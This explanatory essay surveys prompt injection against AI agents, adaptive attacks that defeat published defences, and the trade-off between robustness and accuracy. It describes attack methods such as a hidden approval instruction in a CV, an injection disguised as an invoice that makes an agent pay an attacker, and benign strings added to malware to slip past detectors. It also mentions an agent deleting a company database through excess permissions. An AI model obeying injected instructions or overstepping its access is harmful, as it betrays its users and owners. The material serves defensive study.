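### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Suppose a recruiter asks a language model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* uses this example to explain prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article in December 2025 because he had noticed that many security specialists mistook prompt injection for SQL injection, an older problem.

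SQL injection is an older problem, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the CV as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can put labels around the CV or train the model to distrust it, but the labels are part of the same sequence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes this weakness to the lack of privilege separation between trusted and untrusted text.

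David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer permissions can trick into using its permissions for them. He advises developers to limit what an agent can do with ordinary code, and passes on the rule that when an agent reads material from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads email from strangers would then be unable to issue refunds.

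A model reads instructions and data in a single stream of text, so nobody can guarantee that it will ignore an instruction hidden in the data. This doesn't determine how often attacks succeed, since people also read both in one stream and usually tell them apart. Better training might make successful attacks rare, though an attacker who can try hundreds of times needs to succeed only once.

Refusal is the right response to a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, but it doesn't solve prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user is honest in this case, so the agent has to ignore the hidden instruction and still use the material around it to finish the task.

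Security specialists rank prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications that use language models. It came first in the August 2026 list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. But if the foundation had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The foundation says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if specialists overrated the danger.

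The evidence is clearer for "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third on the list, and a security executive quoted in the announcement (OWASP, 2026) says expert opinion and incident records agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. One example is the access token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database, although no attacker was involved.

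Like the NCSC, the foundation mainly advises designers to assume that somebody will eventually mislead the model, and to restrict what it can then do. These restrictions can also fail. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel described attacks where a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run every command the attack needed.

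### Threat models

Nobody can defend a system against an attacker with unlimited powers, so a claim of security needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. These assumptions determine which inputs belong in $A(x)$ in the formula for worst-case error. A sepsis alert might withstand a visitor who can alter one reading on a bedside monitor, but not an employee who can edit the whole record.

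Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing about how the model works. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may, for instance, know the design but not the weights. Black-box attacks are the most realistic for many products, while white-box tests show how well a defence performs in the worst case.

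In a typical threat model for prompt injection (He et al.), the attacker can place text in the emails, web pages or documents that an agent reads, but cannot alter the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. The attacker also knows which defence the agent uses and can try repeatedly. Security engineers usually assume attackers know this much, because a defence that relies on a secret design fails once someone discovers that design.

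An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Some security researchers use the same term for an attack that improves through repeated attempts, whether or not the attacker knows the defence. A strong test includes both kinds of attack.

### Why defences pass fixed tests and then fail

Many developers test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined how much such tests are worth. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their methods to each one. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

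| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or labels in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% against all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector that screens text | 4 | Over 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% against one; the other failed in every trial |

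Two of the prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard fixed test. One of the trained models had let through 2%, but adaptive attacks against it succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks on one of the hidden checks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

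A fixed test fails to meet two of the conditions that make a test score trustworthy. Developers often design a defence with the public attacks in mind, so the test is no longer independent of the defence it measures. Future attacks also come from a different distribution than past ones, because attackers deliberately look for something new.

The success rates are not estimates of everyday risk. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let them see the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The tests differed between defences, so the table cannot show which kind is best.

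Even a good adaptive test only shows that particular attackers failed. It cannot prove that a better one would fail as well.

### Many attacks, few ideas

Developers often run an automated attacker against their own agent, keep every attack that works, and train the agent to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported results that cast doubt on whether training on more successful attacks produces a stronger agent.

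The researchers ran two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained agents on each collection and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

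| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for good outcomes | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for good outcomes | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying good examples | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but three of the four differences were only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of having more attacks. The finding rests mainly on the first row, where the gap is 20 percentage points and the margin of error is about 21 if the two results are treated as independent. The test was also unusually hard. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*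 that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. The 67% larger collection brought no clear benefit, but the results do not firmly establish that it did harm.

The likely reason is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it earns the same reward for repeating it in different words. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so they can satisfy the measure without finding a new technique. He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique and estimated how well each collection covered the techniques in a set of unfamiliar attacks. Coverage stopped improving early for both tools. A language model did some of the scoring, so the exact values are uncertain.

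PIPETTE gives the attack tool an extra reward when an attack succeeds using a new technique. In its developers' evaluation, attackers with about 250 attempts per task hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 test tasks, depending on the model. PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, so these lower rates reflect both changes.

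## Does making a model robust to attack cost accuracy?

With present methods, making a model robust to attack usually lowers its accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of its test images correctly, while the most robust one labels 93.6% correctly. These figures are clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right. When an attacker can alter every image slightly, the most robust model gets 75.28% right. This figure is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right under a specified attack.

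Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy comes from the task itself or from the way engineers train models today. Most of them study images, where it is easy to limit what an attacker can change. In the most common threat model, the attacker can change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training cases as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each case that an attacker could produce. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

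$$\min_{\theta}\; E\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\delta$ for the change to the input $x$, and $\Delta$ for all the changes that the threat model allows. The training program alternates between two steps:

1. *Attack.* The program adds a small random change to a training image and calculates how the loss depends on each pixel. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It typically repeats this ten times.
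2. *Learn.* The program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label.

Each adjustment changes the model, so the program has to work out new attacks every time, which makes training several times as expensive.

The sepsis model from the last section shows how this can reduce accuracy. An attacker who can move each input by $\epsilon$ can shift the model's weighted sum by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Adversarial training therefore penalises every weight in proportion to $\epsilon$. Roughly, an input is worth using only if its correlation with the outcome is larger than $\epsilon$. The model learns to ignore weaker inputs, and so loses some information about ordinary patients.

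Tsipras and colleagues measured the cost on CIFAR-10 by training the same network in both ways.

| Largest change to a colour value | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 92.2% | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 steps | 92.2% | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 steps | 92.2% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

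At 8 steps, training on a mixture of altered and unaltered images recovered about five points of clean accuracy, bringing it to 84.7%, but lowered robust accuracy by about four points, to 37.6%. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training against weak attacks left clean accuracy at just over 99%.

### A task where the cost is unavoidable

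Tsipras and colleagues also prove that for some tasks no training method can avoid the cost. Their example is abstract, but it works for a hospital too. Suppose half of a group of patients have sepsis ($y = +1$) and half do not ($y = -1$). The model has two kinds of evidence:

- One strong test, $x_1$, is right with probability $p = 0.95$.
- There are also $d = 900$ routine readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their average value is $\eta = 0.1$ in sick patients and −0.1 in healthy ones.

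A single reading is almost useless. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.033$, so its sign is right for 99.9% of patients. An ordinary model will rely on this average because it is more accurate than the test.

Now suppose an attacker can change each reading by $2\eta = 0.2$. This moves a sick patient's average from about 0.1 to about −0.1, where a healthy patient's would be, so the sign of the average is wrong for 99.9% of patients. The strong test is either +1 or −1, and a shift of 0.2 cannot reverse it. A model that uses only the strong test is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

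The theorem says that any model with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof compares ordinary patients with attacked ones. Let $a$ be the model's error rate on ordinary patients whose test is right, and $b$ its error rate on those whose test is wrong. The clean error is $pa + (1-p)b$, which is at most $\delta$.

The attack makes the readings point the wrong way. A sick patient with a correct test now looks exactly like an ordinary healthy patient with a wrong test. The model gets this attacked patient right only when it would get the healthy one wrong, which happens at rate $b$. In the same way, it gets attacked patients with a wrong test right at rate $a$. Therefore

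$$\text{robust accuracy} \le pb + (1-p)a \le \frac{p}{1-p}\big[pa + (1-p)b\big] \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The middle step holds because $p$ is at least 1/2.

With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a model with 99% clean accuracy ($\delta = 0.01$) can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy the cap is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the strong test achieves on its own. Above 95%, each percentage point of clean accuracy lowers the cap by 19 points. More data cannot raise the cap, because it depends on the patients and the attacker, not on the sample size.

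Tsipras and colleagues found the same mechanism in a linear model trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the answer, while adversarial training dropped them. When the researchers let an ordinary model use more of the weak pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell. This confirms that real images contain such weak clues, but it doesn't show how much they matter to a large network.

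### Setting the balance

A model can fail under attack because it was wrong already, or because it was right but too close to changing its answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right but an allowed change could push across the boundary between two answers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a robust error of 24.7%, made up of 6.4% natural error and 18.3% boundary error.

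Zhang and colleagues give an example where reducing natural error increases robust error. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into narrow stripes that alternate between two classes, and an attacker can move any number by the width of a stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but the attacker can move any number into a neighboring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50%.

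This result depends on what counts as an error. When the attacker moves a number into the next stripe, its true class changes, and the first classifier gives the right answer for the new number. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three definitions of robustness that researchers often confuse. They compare the model's answer after the attack with three different things:

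| What researchers compare the answer with | Classifier that knows the stripes | Classifier with one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original label | 0% | 50% |
| The model's own answer before the attack | 0% | 100% |
| The true class of the altered input | 100% | 50% |

Most research on images uses the original label, which is sensible only if the allowed changes never alter what a picture shows.

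Zhang and colleagues turned their formula into a training method called TRADES. Its objective has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_f E\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(X), Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'} \mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X'))\Big]$$

The first term measures how well the model's output $f(X)$ matches the label $Y$. The second ignores the label and measures how far an attacker can move the output by replacing $X$ with an altered version $X'$. The number $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, with a medium-sized network, it had this effect:

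| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

At first, a model gains a lot of robustness for a small loss of clean accuracy, but later it gains little for a similar loss. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and raises robust accuracy by eleven, while going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by only one.

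A better method can also improve clean and robust accuracy at once. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 1$, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the leading earlier form of adversarial training in the same test. At least part of the earlier method's loss of accuracy therefore came from the method itself.

### The size of the cost

Papers on robust models rarely mention how accurate an ordinary model would be. Bunzel supplied this figure for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a fixed set of four attacks. The models fall into four groups, called tracks. The gaps are average differences in clean accuracy between the robust and ordinary models, in percentage points.

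| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched network | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, with a smaller limit | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

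Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best models often have a newer design or more training data. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but about half of these matches (94 of 184) are approximate, because Bunzel used the score of a related design when nobody had published an ordinary score for the same one. The ordinary scores also come from earlier papers and model collections rather than from new tests under the same conditions. Some captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

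The averages include many old models, and newer ones are more accurate. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, about 25 points behind the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the average was 77.4% and the gap was under 14 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is about 2 points behind ordinary networks of a similar design, which score 95% to 96%. The leaderboard has no models from after 2024.

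The robust accuracies are probably too high, because an adaptive attack could succeed where the four standard attacks fail. Calculating a network's exact robust accuracy is usually impractical, according to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). Engineers can instead guarantee a minimum by building networks whose output cannot change by more than their input does.

### Are real images far enough apart?

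Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent for real images. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can move an image by only 0.031. In three other datasets, the closest images from different classes were also separated by at least three times the attack limit, after the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

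If classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is provably both perfectly accurate and robust to any change of up to $r$. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. After a change of up to $r$, it is at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from the others. In CIFAR-10, the classes are at least 0.212 apart, so an image changed by up to 0.031 would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

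The proof requires the classes to be separated for every image that could occur, but Yang and colleagues could only measure the images in the collections. They accept this limit, but expect very similar images from different classes to be too rare to matter in the test sets.

However, a sample can look well separated even when the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose researchers drew 50,000 patients from the hospital example above. With 900 readings per patient, any two would differ a lot in at least one reading. Even the closest sick and healthy patients would be about 3 apart, some 15 times the attacker's limit of 0.2, yet the theorem would still apply. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the classes in Tsipras's example are not truly separated, because its bell curves extend without limit. But their own measurement could not have detected this overlap.

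Their training experiments are better evidence. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.8% accuracy on clean training images and about 93% on the same images under attack, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on new images. The network could therefore represent a rule that was both accurate and robust on its training images, but it failed to extend that rule to new ones.

Dropout is a standard remedy for this kind of failure. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network memorises less. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the original network had not reached a natural limit where one could improve only if the other fell.

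### More data and better training

With limited data, adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when one model could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this with a linear model in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). In a simplified version, the true rule is $y = x_1$, and a second input, $x_2$, has no effect. Neither input varies in the original training data, so a method that prefers small weights sets both weights to 0.

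Adversarial training then adds a correct example in which $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ are all 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 1/2 and 1/2. The model now relies too little on $x_1$ and wrongly relies on $x_2$. If the two inputs vary independently in use, with variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the mean squared error on ordinary cases changes from

$$\lambda_1 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{4}$$

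This is an increase whenever $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$. A few more examples in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ would determine the weights and remove the loss of accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy shrank as they added labelled images, and they suggest it could disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had instead found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but began to reduce it as the training set grew. Neither experiment can establish what would happen with unlimited data.

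Robust self-training adds training data without more labelling by hand. Engineers first train an ordinary model on the labelled images and use it to label many others. They then train a robust model on all the images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the loss of accuracy for linear models when the data contain no noise. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training gave higher accuracy than adversarial training alone on both clean and attacked images, at every training-set size they tried.

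Current training methods also seem to lose some accuracy unnecessarily. The standard method attacks every training image at full strength. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker attacks on borderline images, which the model classified correctly but which an attack of one-tenth the usual strength could make it misclassify. This improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Weakening the attacks on the other images, however, made the model much less robust.

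Designers can also combine an accurate model with a robust one. *MixedNUTS* (2024) adjusts the models' confidence before mixing their answers and needs no further training. The table compares it with the most robust model on each test.

| Test | Most robust model: clean | Most robust model: robust | MixedNUTS: clean | MixedNUTS: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 95.2% | 69.7% |
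| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 81.5% | 58.5% |

The mixture gives designers more options for balancing clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff. The exchange is good on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by eight points and robust accuracy falls by three. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises by less than two points and robust accuracy falls by more than five.

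### Attacks that change what a picture shows

Larger models and more data might eventually close the remaining gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula for the loss:

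$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but $E$ remains. A further adjustment accounts for the quality of the artificial images. The formula helped the researchers train a model with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time. It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

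To find out what causes the limit, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong. They also got many wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their overall score would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, robust accuracy would be 79.5% for the model and about 96% for people.

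These estimates are rough. Three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than human vision. The prediction also extends far beyond the experiments and assumes that future networks and training methods will resemble those of 2024.

### What is inherent and what is not

The model of Bartoldson and colleagues had a robust error of 26.3%. About 7.3 points of this came from invalid images, which no classifier should be expected to give their original labels. The other 19 points came from images that people could still recognise, so better methods could in principle remove most of that error.

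The loss of clean accuracy also seems to come mainly from training methods. In 2018, adversarial training at the usual attack limit of 8 steps lowered the clean accuracy of the network in Tsipras's experiment by nearly 13 points. The best model of 2024, tested on the same kind of pictures with the same attack limit, was only about 2 points less accurate than similar ordinary networks. The task cannot account for a change that large. Nobody has shown that the last few points of loss will disappear too, and the loss on CIFAR-100 is still large.

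No future method will get round Tsipras's theorem on the tasks it describes. Classifying ordinary photographs is probably not such a task, at least not to the extent that the measured gaps suggest. A photograph's label describes what people see in it, so an attack that changes most of what they see also changes the correct label. By contrast, a patient still has sepsis after someone alters the readings, and a malicious program is still malicious after its author disguises it. The theorem therefore matters more in medicine and computer security than in the image tests that dominate the research.

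### Machine-learned antivirus

Hoffman (2021) explains in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a CSET paper, that antivirus software that learns from examples faces this problem. Such a program might detect 99% of ordinary malware and still miss a file that an attacker has disguised. Researchers showed this with a highly accurate commercial product. They found that its model strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files. When they added those sequences to malicious files, the product let the files through.

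A simple scoring model shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose the software blocks any file that scores above 5, and a malicious file has suspicious features worth 8 points. The attacker adds text typical of harmless programs, which is worth −4, so the score falls to 4 and the file gets through.

One defence is a "monotonic" model, which learns only from signs of malice. No weight can be negative, so adding harmless text never lowers the score. But that text is useful evidence when no attacker has planted it. A legitimate backup program that encrypts files may also have suspicious features worth 8 points. The first model lets the program through because it contains its maker's usual text, while the monotonic model ignores that text and blocks it. Hoffman reports that such models are less accurate overall, and that an attacker may still find other ways past them.

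Defenders also have to keep adjusting the balance between accuracy and robustness. New malware appears all the time, so they must retrain their models often, and each retraining can make a model rely on another clue that attackers can fake. Attackers can test their files against the product until one gets through, or plant misleading examples in the data developers collect. Hoffman notes that only a tiny fraction of research on robustness deals with computer security, so there is little evidence about how large the trade-off is in practice.

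More training examples would not help the scoring model, because the attacker can add the harmless text to any file. Antivirus companies get more useful evidence by running suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch what a program does. Malware has to carry out its harmful function at some point, so its behaviour is harder to fake than its text. Microsoft's antivirus service uses three monotonic models alongside other kinds of defence.

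In the terms of Tsipras's theorem, the sandbox makes the strong evidence more reliable. If it raises $p$ from 95% to 99%, the maximum robust accuracy of a model with 99% clean accuracy rises from 19% to 99%.

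## What does protecting an AI agent cost in usefulness, time and money?

An agent could avoid prompt injection by refusing every task, but it would then be useless to its owner. Less extreme protections also usually reduce an agent's ordinary performance to some degree, as they do for robust image classifiers. Protected agents leave more tasks unfinished, use more computation and ask people more questions.

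### How AgentDojo measures the price

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office suite with email and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They contain 97 user tasks in total, such as paying a bill stored in a file. Each setting also has a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every goal from the same setting, which gave 629 attack cases in the first version and 949 in later ones.

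In an attacked case, the attacker's instruction sits in something the agent will read during the task, such as the bill. The benchmark reports three figures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

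The last two don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can ignore the attacker and still fail the task. Ordinary code decides each result by checking, for example, whether money moved. Using a language model as the judge would be risky, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

With only 97 user tasks, a benign utility of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences mean little. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), utility under attack also includes some cases that even a perfect agent would fail, because the injected text replaces information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill. Office tasks make up 41% of the user tasks but 59% of the 949 attacked cases, so an agent that is good at office work can score higher under attack than without an attack.

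### Detectors that filter what the agent reads

A detector is a separate model that checks each document, email or web page before the agent sees it and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the original AgentDojo tests, a detector reduced the attack success rate to 8%. But the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when not under attack fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) attributes this loss to false alarms.

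Newer agents show a similar loss of usefulness. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PIGuard, a detector they set up to score each sentence and delete suspicious ones. They used 57 of AgentDojo's tasks, leaving out the office suite because many agents could not handle its long documents. DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 51 of the 57 tasks (89.5%) without the detector and 31 (54.4%) with it.

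PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the injections over six rounds, given only each version's success rate. These adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases. In one example against GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack was a message telling the agent to make a payment, which PIGuard deleted. The rewritten attack looked like an ordinary invoice with a notice that the payee's account had changed. None of its sentences read like an instruction, so PIGuard left the text in place and the agent paid the attacker.

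How much usefulness an agent loses to protection depends heavily on the kind of document. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the agent completed 15 of 16 banking tasks without PIGuard and all 16 with it. In travel, PIGuard reduced the number of completed tasks from 16 of 20 to one.

The benefit of a defence depends on how well the model already resists attacks. Adaptive attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 1.8% of cases with no defence and 0.8% with PIGuard. PIGuard also cut the model's benign utility, the share of tasks it completes when not under attack, from 70.2% to 47.4%, a loss few users would accept for that gain in security.

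A filter that takes the user's request into account can do less harm to an agent's usefulness. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's benign utility was 91.2% with DataFilter, a language model that is given the request along with each document, and 89.5% with no defense. But DataFilter lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks only from 16.5% to 14.7%.

Bhowmik studied four defences for an agent's long-term memory during ordinary conversations, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The defences increased token use by 0% to 4.5%, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points. Two of the defences never blocked anything. A third withheld at least one memory on 15% of questions, and a blind check of 50 removals found no good reason for 48 of them. Such mistakes would matter more on questions that depend on the missing memory.

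An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to that defence, but 2.9 of those points came from comparing agents that ran on different language models.

### Models trained to ignore injected instructions

Developers can instead train the agent's own model to resist injected instructions. In SecAlign, one of the best-known methods, each training example contains a user's request, a document with an injected instruction, and two answers. Training makes the model more likely to give the answer that follows the user's request and less likely to give the one that follows the injection. The method doesn't require a second model while the agent is running.

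Early versions of SecAlign seemed to make agents less useful. *PromptArmor* (2025) excludes it from its comparison on the grounds that SecAlign did poorly on AgentDojo even without attacks. Two studies from October 2026 report better results.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with a later version of SecAlign. A language model has many "attention heads", which control how much each word draws on earlier ones. The method marks text as trusted or untrusted and learns how much each head should draw on the untrusted text. It adjusts 46,080 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B, while SecAlign adjusts 349 million.

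| Test of Llama-3.3-70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Attention method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, benign utility | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn (more open-ended tasks), benign utility | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions), no worked examples | 67.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, five worked examples in the prompt | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| Success rate of the best adaptive attack | 99% | 82% | 1% |

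SecAlign and the attention method both reduced usefulness in ways that AgentDojo alone does not show. SecAlign's accuracy collapsed when the prompt contained worked examples, because the model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. The attention method avoided this problem, but the agent lost nearly half of its utility on AgentDyn.

An audit in *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on another trained defence, suggests the same kind of damage. The defended model was marked wrong on 46 mathematics questions that the undefended model had answered correctly. In 20 of them, its final answer switched to an unrelated problem. Another 12 answers were correct but marked wrong because of how they were extracted or formatted, 10 were incomplete, and only four contained reasoning errors.

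The adaptive attacks in the table came from a second language model that learned, by trial and error, to write injections for a separate set of tasks. SecAlign let through 82% of them but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so it is another defence that passes a fixed test and then fails against adaptive attacks. The attention method let through only 1%, but that figure may understate its weakness, because this kind of attacker learns from its successes and had very few when it practised on that method. In tests on a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, attackers who could see the weights still succeeded in half the cases, though they needed about three times as much computation as they did without the defence.

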